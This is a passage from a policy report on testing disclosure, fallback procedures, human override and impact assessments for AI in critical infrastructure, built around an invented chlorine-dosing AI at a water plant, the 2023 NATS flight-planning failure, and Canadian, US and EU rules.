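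EASA's most ambitious request is for a *generalisation bound*, a guarantee of how much worse the model could perform in service than it did in development. One formula in the guidance puts the gap below

√( (*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and *d* measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. Suppose the invented plant has two years of records, or 210,240 settings, and a fairly small model with *d* = 10,000. With δ at 5%, the bound is about 0.42. So a model that was wrong 1% of the time in development could be wrong up to 43% of the time in service, which is useless as a guarantee. EASA acknowledges this problem for large models such as neural networks. It suggests getting a bound from test data in the meantime, which requires a large test set and leads back to the same kind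 of arithmetic as 3/*n*.

Much of this guidance is still unfinished:

- EASA (2026) released a proposed third version in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which no person may be present. The invented plant is closest to that last category, so the guidance that fits it best is also the least settled.
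- EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they don't yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI.
- The industry's own standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing it, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

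*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, concluded that certification needs significant advances before AI can safely take on critical functions in aircraft. A utility therefore can't yet ask its supplier for a certificate establishing that an AI system is safe for a critical role, but it can use the contract to ask for the tests.

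In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests they ask applicants whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". An agency could answer the same question in public with a single table.

### A results table worth publishing

The US federal inventory falls far short of this. Only one of the extra questions that OMB asks about deployed high-impact uses is about testing, and it is multiple-choice: "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" OMB also asks agencies to describe the data they used to train or evaluate the model, but not how many trials they ran or how many the system failed. A plant that had tested its AI on ten dry days could truthfully give the same answer as one that had replayed 300 storms.

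The invented utility could publish the following table instead. A setting counts as a failure if it falls outside the range that the plant's chemists later calculate was safe, and a storm or simulated fault counts as a failure if it leads to any such setting. All the results are made up.

| Condition and method | Trials | Failures | Worst result | Operators in the same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
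| Ordinary water, shadow running | 25,920 settings over 90 days | 0 | None | 3 failures |
| Heavy rain, replay | 40 storms | 2 | 0.6 milligrams per litre too low for 35 minutes | 1 failure |
| Stuck chlorine sensor, simulation | 60 | 4 | At the minimum dose for 50 minutes | Not measured |
| Stale readings that look new, simulation | 60 | 0 | None | Not measured |
| Lost link to the pump, simulation | 20 | 0 | None | Not measured |
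| Water colder than 4°C | Not tested | | | Operators set the dose |
| Sensor fault during a storm | Not tested | | | Not measured |

The stuck-sensor result should stop the launch, because underdosed water reaches the first customer in 45 minutes and the fault lasted 50 minutes in the worst trial. The utility would have to add a safeguard, such as an alarm that sounds when a reading doesn't change at all for several minutes, and then run the trials again. It should publish both sets of results.

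The storm results are harder to interpret. The AI failed in two of 40 storms and the operators failed in one, a difference far too small to show that the AI is worse. But with so few trials, the AI's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would mean failing in about two storms a year. The utility could reasonably decide to have operators set the dose during storms until it has tested the AI on more of them.

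In the first line, the AI had no failures and the operators had three. Even this excellent result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the two were equally reliable, all three failures would still be the operators' one time in eight. The comparison in the last column is still worth publishing, because without it readers would compare the AI with perfection, when the realistic alternative is a tired person on a night shift, who also makes mistakes.

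The untested conditions may be the most useful part of the table. An outsider such as the state's drinking-water inspector can rarely find an error in 25,920 settings, but can easily see that nobody has tested a sensor fault during a storm, and ask why. That combination is probably more common than it looks, because debris is most likely to foul a sensor during a storm.

A water utility will reasonably worry about the headline "AI fails water safety tests". If publishing failures leads only to bad press, officials will learn to run gentler tests or define failure more narrowly. The utility can limit this by publishing its definition of failure and the list of planned tests before running them, so that anyone can see if a test later disappears. It should also give the software version and the dates. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* covers how to document such tests, so the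 utility doesn't have to invent a format for the underlying records.

An agency can produce a table like this even if the supplier won't let it examine the model. OMB's memorandum requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test in another way, such as by sending the system inputs and recording the outputs, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results. The first method is better because the agency sees the failures itself. Every test in the utility's table needs only the sensor readings that go into the AI and the dose that comes out.

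## Fallback procedures and human override

The fictional water utility's test results depend on operators setting the chlorine dose when the water is colder than 4°C, and perhaps during storms. The AI could also fail without warning. In each case, customers rely on the *fallback*, the arrangement that keeps a service running safely when the AI fails or somebody switches it off.

An outsider needs to know who can override the system, where that person is and how long they will take to step in. The statement "a human can override the system" is true but nearly useless, and officials' assurance that controllers may ignore SMART's advice is only slightly better.

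### What the disclosure should state

The hypothetical utility could answer six questions in one table. It plans to leave the plant unstaffed at night once the AI is running, so some answers depend on the time of day.

| Question | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the fallback? | A chlorine reading that is out of range or hasn't changed for several minutes, water outside the conditions of use, or a lost link to the pump | The same |
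| Who may switch the AI off? | Either operator on duty, without asking a manager | The on-call operator, after reaching the plant |
| What takes over? | An operator, who sets the dose from a printed chart | The same |
| How long does it take? | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| How many trained staff are at the plant? | Two | None |
| When did staff last rehearse it? | In May, when it took 18 minutes | Never |

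The triggers should be measurable, because an operator who has to judge whether the AI "seems wrong" will probably wait for another reading or two. Operators also need the authority to switch off the AI without asking a manager. Switching it off can cost money and look like panic, so an operator who has to ask first may hesitate. A reader can tell from the rehearsal line whether the 20 minutes is a measurement or a guess.

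### Twenty minutes by day, sixty at night

Suppose a fault at noon makes the AI underdose the water. Detection takes 5 minutes, the operator takes 5 more to acknowledge the alarm, and the switch to manual takes 10, so the plant is back under control at 12:20. The first underdosed water would reach a customer at 12:45, so the operator has 25 minutes to spare.

In the ten minutes allowed for the switch, the operator has to correct the dose and close a valve ahead of the first customer so that the city draws on its storage tanks. Without the valve, the fallback would fail even during the day, because correcting the dose at the plant does not fix the water already in the pipe.

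Now suppose the same fault happens at 2:00 in the morning. The alarm goes off at 2:05 and the on-call operator answers the phone at 2:10, but has to travel for 40 minutes. The operator arrives at 2:50 and has the plant under manual control at 3:00. By then, underdosed water has been reaching customers for 15 minutes.

A better alarm wouldn't solve this, because the operator would still need 55 minutes even if the alarm detected the fault instantly. The utility would have to find someone who lives within 25 minutes of the plant, and that would leave no margin. The public couldn't learn about this overnight delay from the statement "a human can override the system," which is as true at 2:00 in the morning as it is at noon.

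The utility could keep an operator at the plant overnight, or let the on-call operator switch the AI off from home, though a remote connection also gives attackers a way in. A cheaper solution is probably to let ordinary automation take over first. The pump controller could switch to a fixed formula based on flow and close the valve within a minute of the alarm, which would make the total six minutes at any hour. The formula would waste some chlorine, and a false alarm would sometimes close the valve unnecessarily, but customers would not have to depend on how quickly an operator could drive to the plant.

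Nine security agencies from seven countries recommend that operators have mechanisms to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the recommendation in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.

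All these figures are based on the alarm going off within five minutes. In the utility's first tests, a stuck sensor kept the dose at its minimum for 50 minutes, so the utility should use the detection time measured in tests of the new alarm. The fallback also must not depend on the part that failed. A formula that uses only the flow of water will still work if the chlorine sensor fails, but a second copy of the AI would rely on the same bad readings.

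### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

NATS, the British air traffic provider, had a backup of the second kind. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, its system for processing airlines' flight plans failed. The software involved no AI, but few fallback failures have such a detailed public record. An independent panel reconstructed the day's events in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

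At 8:32 that morning, the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched the route for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But the plan the airline had filed used DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave the UK before it arrived. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that nothing false would reach the controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

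The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. NATS and its supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and failed connections to other systems. It was well designed for that, but it offered no protection against an error in the software that both systems shared.

NATS then had to fall back on people typing in flight plans. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The Swanwick control centre had seven terminals for the work. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but NATS had not trained its staff there to enter full plans. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which grew less accurate as flights changed.

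| Local time | Time since the failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stop |
| 9:06 | 0:34 | NATS first contacts the on-call specialist engineer, who is at home |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The specialist and the duty manager agree that the specialist will come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out |
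| 12:39 | 4:07 | NATS's design expert holds a call with the software's supplier |
| 13:00 | 4:28 | Restrictions tighten to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last restrictions end |

The same subtraction as at the water plant gives a shortfall of almost two hours, because the stored data lasted four hours and the repair took almost six. In practice NATS had even less time, because it estimates that after about two hours there are too many flight plan changes for staff to enter by hand.

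The regulator estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, some 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting directly from the failure, which the panel called a significant achievement by NATS staff. The fallback kept people safe but stopped much of an essential service, so a disclosure should state how much service the fallback can sustain, as well as whether it is safe.

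#### Who was on duty

NATS scheduled its engineers mainly around planned maintenance rather than air traffic. On public holidays, when it planned no specialist maintenance, the specialists were on call at home. Airlines and airports told the panel that the holiday when the incident happened was one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. The specialist could not do a full restart remotely and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Because of NATS's escalation rules, nobody sought help from its own design expert for more than three hours, or from the supplier for more than four. No single person was in charge of the incident.

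The specialist's journey probably wasn't the decisive delay. Restarting the system after the specialist arrived didn't fix it, because the faulty flight plan was still first in the queue and shut the system down again each time it reconnected. The supplier's engineers estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting them, and the system was working again 1 hour and 48 minutes after the 12:39 call. If NATS had made that call an hour into the failure and the work had gone equally fast, the system would have been back at about 11:20, with more than an hour of stored data left. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because NATS's earlier efforts had helped the supplier rule out other causes.

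#### What a disclosure could have exposed

No disclosure would have warned anyone about the duplicate code for Devil's Lake. NATS and the supplier said they could not reasonably have found the problem through safety checks before the system went into use, and the system had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans. The panel was more critical, because NATS had specified in its own design document that the software should handle duplicate codes, and the supplier missed this when it wrote the code.

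NATS later discovered that the original 2018 software would have sent the unusual flight plan to a person and kept running. The supplier had dropped the relevant check in a 2021 rewrite, and NATS hadn't known the check existed. So some of the 15 million successes presumably came from a version that would not have failed that morning.

A table like the water utility's would have shown almost everything else, including that the backup ran the same software as the main system, that manual entry could handle less than a tenth of normal traffic, and that the specialist was 90 minutes away on holidays. An airline's operations manager could have understood this without reading any code, and had a strong reason to complain, since the failure cost airlines about £65 million.

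Complaints might not have changed much. NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to handle 80% of the load by hand, and 102 more, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million, to keep specialists on site at all times. The panel accepted that such a large manual operation wasn't worth the money or the extra errors, but it recommended matching engineer staffing to the level of traffic. Some other improvements, such as calling the supplier sooner, would have cost very little.

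The regulator was unlikely to press NATS on fallback capacity without being prompted. It had chosen not to audit any of the upgrades to the system, and when deciding what to audit, it didn't ordinarily consider how much traffic a fallback could handle, as long as the fallback was safe. The panel recommended giving more weight to capacity and wanted the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. On the day of the failure, NATS's telephone conference system could not cope with the number of people who needed updates, which the panel thought a realistic test should have revealed. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *NATS August 2023 failure review*, the public got the full findings on 14 November 2024, more than 14 months after the failure.

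### Whether operators notice, and whether they can still do the job

The invented plant's 20 minutes also depend on an operator who believes the alarm and remembers how to dose by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that as an automated system improves, people find it harder to step in reliably, because they get less practice and the failures become rarer and stranger.

Automation bias leads people to follow a system's bad advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag. The second error is more dangerous at a water plant where the AI doses chemicals by itself, since an operator may take the absence of alerts to mean that the water is fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed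 AI more favourably.

Results from such experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly, and the bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work. A water operator who drinks the water has a strong reason to check it, but may still stop checking after watching the AI work perfectly for eight months, and short experiments can't easily reproduce that experience.

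#### Evidence on lost skills

The most direct evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from medicine. In colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with procedures done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

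A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the difference from their starting rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patient differences and other factors.

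The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish fall. Also, the Polish doctors worked at centres that routinely used AI, while the Norwegians had gone back to working without it and may have regained any skill they had lost. Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven in this setting.

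We can't learn much from either study about a plant that runs itself. A doctor with AI still guides the instrument and looks at every image, and so practices most of the skill daily. An operator at the hypothetical plant would set no doses. Airline pilots may be a closer comparison. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in *Human Factors* that concluded cockpit automation erodes pilots' fine manual flying skills. CISA and its partners warn of the same loss of skill among industrial operators.

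#### Which remedies help

The remedy with the best experimental support is probably *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites research that found it can reduce overreliance. It suits advisory use but can't work for a closed loop that changes settings 288 times a day. The operators in Pima County, who accept nearly every recommended dose, could write down their own figure before seeing the model's.

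Telling people from the start how good a system is also seems to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies and notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. The utility could therefore show its operators the AI's failed tests, including the stuck sensor, before they see months of good results. This takes almost no extra work if the utility is already publishing the results.

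Practice is the obvious way to maintain manual skill, though there is little evidence on how much is enough. The utility might have each operator set the dose by hand for one shift a month. It should also run unannounced drills and time them. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, did this in a simulated formaldehyde plant, where 92 participants, mostly young chemical engineers in training, had to respond when automatic controls or a supply valve failed. The simulator logged how long each person took to switch from automatic to manual. A real plant's control system can keep the same record, so the utility could publish the slowest time from its last ten drills instead of an estimate.

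### What the rules require

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to periodically train the operators of high-impact AI on the specific system they use. It also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a good fallback could argue that its existing practices don't include one. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive this requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

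A footnote in the memorandum allows an AI-enabled safety mechanism to act without human approval when it must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. This exception makes sense for something like an emergency brake, because stopping is almost always the safer choice. The chlorine controller is different, because both too much and too little chlorine can hurt people. An agency shouldn't be able to use the footnote to exempt an ordinary control loop from human approval just because the loop is fast.

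The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a person must be able to do. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers the power to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output, and to use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". The safe-state condition is the most useful part for infrastructure, because a stop button that only shut off the invented plant's chlorine pump would let untreated water flow to the city. The supplier therefore has to work out what a safe state is, and the utility could publish it.

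Article 14 also calls for the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy because it doesn't give them more time or a second sensor. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can build an excellent stop button, but it won't help if nobody is in the plant to press it. These duties won't apply to infrastructure until December 2027.

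The guidance from CISA and its partners fits the invented plant best. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to a system without AI, and to add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing emergency procedures. They also advise training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

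The invented plant can't have a person approve every dose, and the guidance doesn't call for that. Where AI is actively changing how equipment runs, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. An alarm that switches the plant to a fixed formula and calls an operator would probably satisfy it. But the guidance is voluntary and states that it imposes no requirements.

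None of these provisions requires an agency to publish its fallback times. The closest is OMB's inventory, in which agencies report whether a deployed high-impact system has a fail-safe. If the invented plant were federal, its agency could report that it has one, even though the operator would arrive five minutes after the first underdosed water reached a customer.

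## Impact assessments and independent review

The system card, test results and fallback times describe a system, and an impact assessment records the decision about whether it is safe enough to switch on, with the reasons. An independent review lets someone outside the project challenge that decision. Canada probably has the most detailed public rules for both, although it wrote them for decisions about people rather than for machinery.

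### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score determines which safeguards a system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

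| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, including health, rights and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **75** |

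The department adds up its risk points and divides by 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 out of 75), it takes 15% off its risk score.

Because of that threshold, one point on a questionnaire can determine whether anybody looks at a benefit claim. Suppose a system for processing claims has 90 risk points. With 59 mitigation points it gets no deduction, so its score is 53% and it is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each claim. With 60 mitigation points its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II, where the software may make that decision.

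Under the scoring rules, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a team that never found out whether a harm would be reversible gets a lower risk score than a team that checked and found it would be permanent. An agency that borrows the questionnaire should reverse the rule for risk questions.

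Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported two early criticisms from the researcher Fenwick McKelvey. He thought a questionnaire might be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score left room for interpretation. Both criticisms seem fair, but departments publish their answers as well as the score, so an outsider who doubts the score can look for the answer that produced it.

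### What each level requires

The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reported that departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply.

The table lists the duties at each level. The entries on human decisions and approval come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the draft of the latest amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The peer review entries follow the current guidance.

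| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the assessment before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, who write separate reports |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Who approves the launch | Nobody in 2023, an assistant deputy minister in the draft | The same as Level I | The department's most senior civil servant | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

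The adopted amendments differ from the draft at least in their numbering, so anyone relying on a particular duty should check the directive itself. Under one proposal in the draft, departments would have to document each time a person overrides the system. This would be valuable for infrastructure, and members of Congress wanted the same information about the FAA's SMART tool.

A department completes the assessment twice, once when it starts designing the system and again shortly before launch. It publishes the second version on a government website in English and French. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, recommended releasing assessments and summaries of peer reviews before launch, and the 2023 version of the directive made this a requirement.

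### How the peer review works

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends allowing one to three months for a peer review. The department chooses the reviewers, who may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a company. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience. They first check that the assessment is accurate and the impact level is right. If answers in the assessment need correcting, the reviewers stop until the department has resolved the problem, because every other duty depends on the impact level.

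The final report lists the reviewers, their affiliations and the model version they examined. It separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response and presents both documents to the senior official responsible for the program before launch.

This is a good design with some weaknesses. Reviewers get access to the model only "where possible", and they may assess the documents without repeating the department's tests. The department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the report if it gives a reason, such as security or intellectual property. It writes that summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. The guide only encourages the department to publish its response, so a reader could see a serious objection and never learn what the department did about it.

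Payment is a harder problem because the guide lists it as a possible conflict of interest, but few qualified engineers can spend a month reviewing somebody else's software for free. The guide recommends documenting the payment and, where possible, sending it to the reviewer's institution. Publishing the amount would also help.

### Why it doesn't cover infrastructure

None of this would apply to a Canadian version of the invented water plant. The directive covers *administrative decisions*, which affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as granting a benefit, admitting a traveller or appointing a public servant. All of the qualifying examples involve a *client*, meaning a person or business dealing with the government, and setting a chlorine dose is not a decision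 about a client.

The directive probably doesn't cover chlorine dosing, although a lawyer could argue that each dose affects 400,000 customers' interest in safe water. The directive's duties include telling clients about decisions and explaining how to challenge them, but nobody can appeal an individual dose like the one at 2:05 a.m.

The directive also applies only to federal departments and agencies, about 97 of them. In Canada, cities usually run the water plants, provinces or companies run most of the power grids, and Nav Canada, a private non-profit corporation, runs air traffic control. As a result, a federal department using AI to decide which companies to investigate could need a published assessment, while a company using AI to control dangerous equipment would not.

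The Canadian scope is still better than the American one in two ways. The directive covers any system that contributes to a decision, even by giving an officer a summary, so Canadian officials don't have to argue about whether advice is a "principal basis". It also covers pilots that affect real clients, while OMB's memorandum M-25-21 exempts limited pilots from its minimum safeguards.

Extending the directive to infrastructure would require changing its scoring and its rule on human decisions, as well as deleting the word "client". Almost a third of the risk points concern data, which makes sense for an office that holds people's medical and financial records. The chlorine controller reads flow and temperature. If it scored nothing on data, it could get at most 114 of the 169 points (67%), too few for Level IV even if a failure would make a whole city ill. At Level III, a person would have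 to make the final decision on all 105,120 doses a year, which would rule out closed-loop control. That may be right for some systems, but it shouldn't happen because of a rule written for benefit claims.

The scope guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems it doesn't cover. An infrastructure agency could usefully adopt the directive's practices of publishing answers, peer review and approval by a named official, and replace its scoring with a simpler test of what happens when the system fails.

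### What the assessments have achieved

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money cited a Globe and Mail report that only one had been submitted early on, by the Treasury Board itself. Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transportation agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the national police among the bodies that had completed assessments.

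In November 2025 the Government of Canada released another impact assessment, for a tool that helps assess applications to extend study permits. Its portal also has assessments for a veterans' mental health benefit and for software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination. All three assessments concern decisions about people, as the directive's scope would suggest.

Twenty-two assessments in more than four years of mandatory compliance could mean that departments had few systems to assess or that many departments ignored the rule. Outsiders cannot tell which without a reliable count of the systems that needed an assessment. In the draft amendments, the Government of Canada proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. That would help the Secretariat check compliance, but only for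 the systems that departments declared.

There is little evidence on how complete the assessments are. The 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more space for explanation, which suggests that officials had found earlier answers too brief. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) criticises Canada's separate AI register, which officials compiled partly from these assessments. The paper concludes that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" when it should present decisions that people can contest, and warns of accountability becoming a performance. An assessment can also fail in this way if a department answers every question but nobody can use the answers to object.

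No public study appears to show that an assessment changed or stopped a project. Such changes may well have happened, because a team that learns its system is heading for Level IV has a strong reason to redesign it. But departments have to publish only the second assessment, so readers can't tell a design that improved between the two from one that was good from the start. Publishing both would take almost no extra work, since the first already exists, and would provide the best available evidence on whether the assessments work.

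### The American, European and state versions

OMB's M-25-21 requires seven things in the impact assessment for a high-impact system:

1. its purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
2. the quality of the data and whether the model suits the job
3. its potential impacts and the planned ways of reducing them
4. when the agency will reassess it, including after a significant modification
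5. its costs and expected savings
6. the comments of an independent reviewer
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

For a water plant, the third item is weak. It calls for documentation of effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and its one example of harm is unlawful discrimination. It also covers the impacts of "using or not using AI", which could include illness, but an official who followed the wording closely might discuss privacy at length without mentioning chlorine. The memorandum's separate testing requirement partly compensates, because agencies must prepare risk-reduction plans that reflect what they expect to happen in real use.

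The memorandum requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers but not their assessments, so the public can learn more about cases that receive waivers than about those that don't.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and companies that provide public services to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. They must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines with a template, according to the Council of the EU.

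Those questions would suit the water plant, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. The exemption is understandable, because a bad chlorine dose is mainly a safety problem and the Act deals with safety by regulating suppliers. But suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, with no outside body, and they can't assess a particular city's pipes or night shifts. The supplier duties also don't start until December 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

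Two American states have tried a similar approach. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, passed in 2023, bars state agencies from deploying an AI system until they have assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. The assessment doesn't cover harms that fall on everyone equally, so a system that added too little of a treatment chemical to the whole water supply would pass. New York's LOADinG Act of 2024 originally required state agencies to assess automated systems, including their effects on safety, before using them. Lawmakers amended it early in 2025, and its disclosure requirements now centre on software for employment decisions and a state inventory of AI.

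| | Canada's AIA | M-25-21 | EU Article 27 | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Decisions about clients | High-impact uses, including safety | Fundamental rights | Discrimination |
| Would cover the chlorine controller | No | Only if a federal agency ran it | No | Only if a state agency ran it |
| Reviewer required before use | An expert, from Level II upwards | A colleague outside the project | None | None |
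| What the public sees | The completed assessment | No assessment required | A summary, if the user is a public authority | Whether the agency did an assessment |

A city-owned water utility in the United States falls outside all four, so its council would have to write the requirement itself.

### Who should review the system

An agency can ask a colleague, hire an outside expert, submit the system to a safety regulator, or wait for a public auditor.

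| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Speed | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the project | Weak | Good, since they already work there | Days or weeks | Nothing |
| Outside expert | Moderate, because the agency chooses and often pays them | Whatever the agency agrees to give | One to three months | A report or summary, if the rules or contract require it |
| Safety regulator | Strong, unless it belongs to the operator | Can often compel answers and inspect the site | Months or years | Varies widely |
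| Public auditor | Very strong | Broad legal powers, but perhaps few engineers | Many months, and usually after launch | Usually a full report |

M-25-21 requires only that a colleague do the review. A good colleague can be very useful. An engineer from another plant, for example, knows which alarms operators ignore and doesn't need a security clearance or a contract. But the colleague may report to the same director who has promised the launch date, and the memorandum doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular expertise. The reviewer's comments have to reach the person accepting the risk, but nobody has to answer them.

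Outside experts risk less by objecting than agency staff do, but an agency can withhold unfavorable documents from them. Their report should therefore list what they requested and did not receive.

A regulator can solve the access problem if it chooses to examine the system. Before Britain's air traffic failure of August 2023, the Civil Aviation Authority had decided not to audit any of the upgrades to the flight planning system that failed. In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, through an office within the agency. That office may be excellent, but passengers will see its reviews as internal, even if its staff did not work on the project.

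Auditors have the most freedom to publish criticism, but their reviews almost always come too late to affect deployment. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the GAO to review SMART, and the FAA deployed it nationwide 28 days later. Auditors are better placed to check after a year whether the agency kept the promises in its impact assessment.

The invented utility should probably use several of these. An engineer from a neighbouring plant could read the failure analysis while changes are still easy to make. A hired expert could then write the public review before the AI sets its first live dose, and the state's drinking-water inspector could check the dose limits, which are already part of the inspector's work. The choice of expert matters most, and the city council should make it, because a utility that picks its own reviewer has an obvious reason to pick a lenient one.

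### The comparison with nuclear plants

In its 2025 submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the AI safety group AIGS Canada called for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear licensing is a helpful comparison because the regulator publishes its reasoning before a plant operates.

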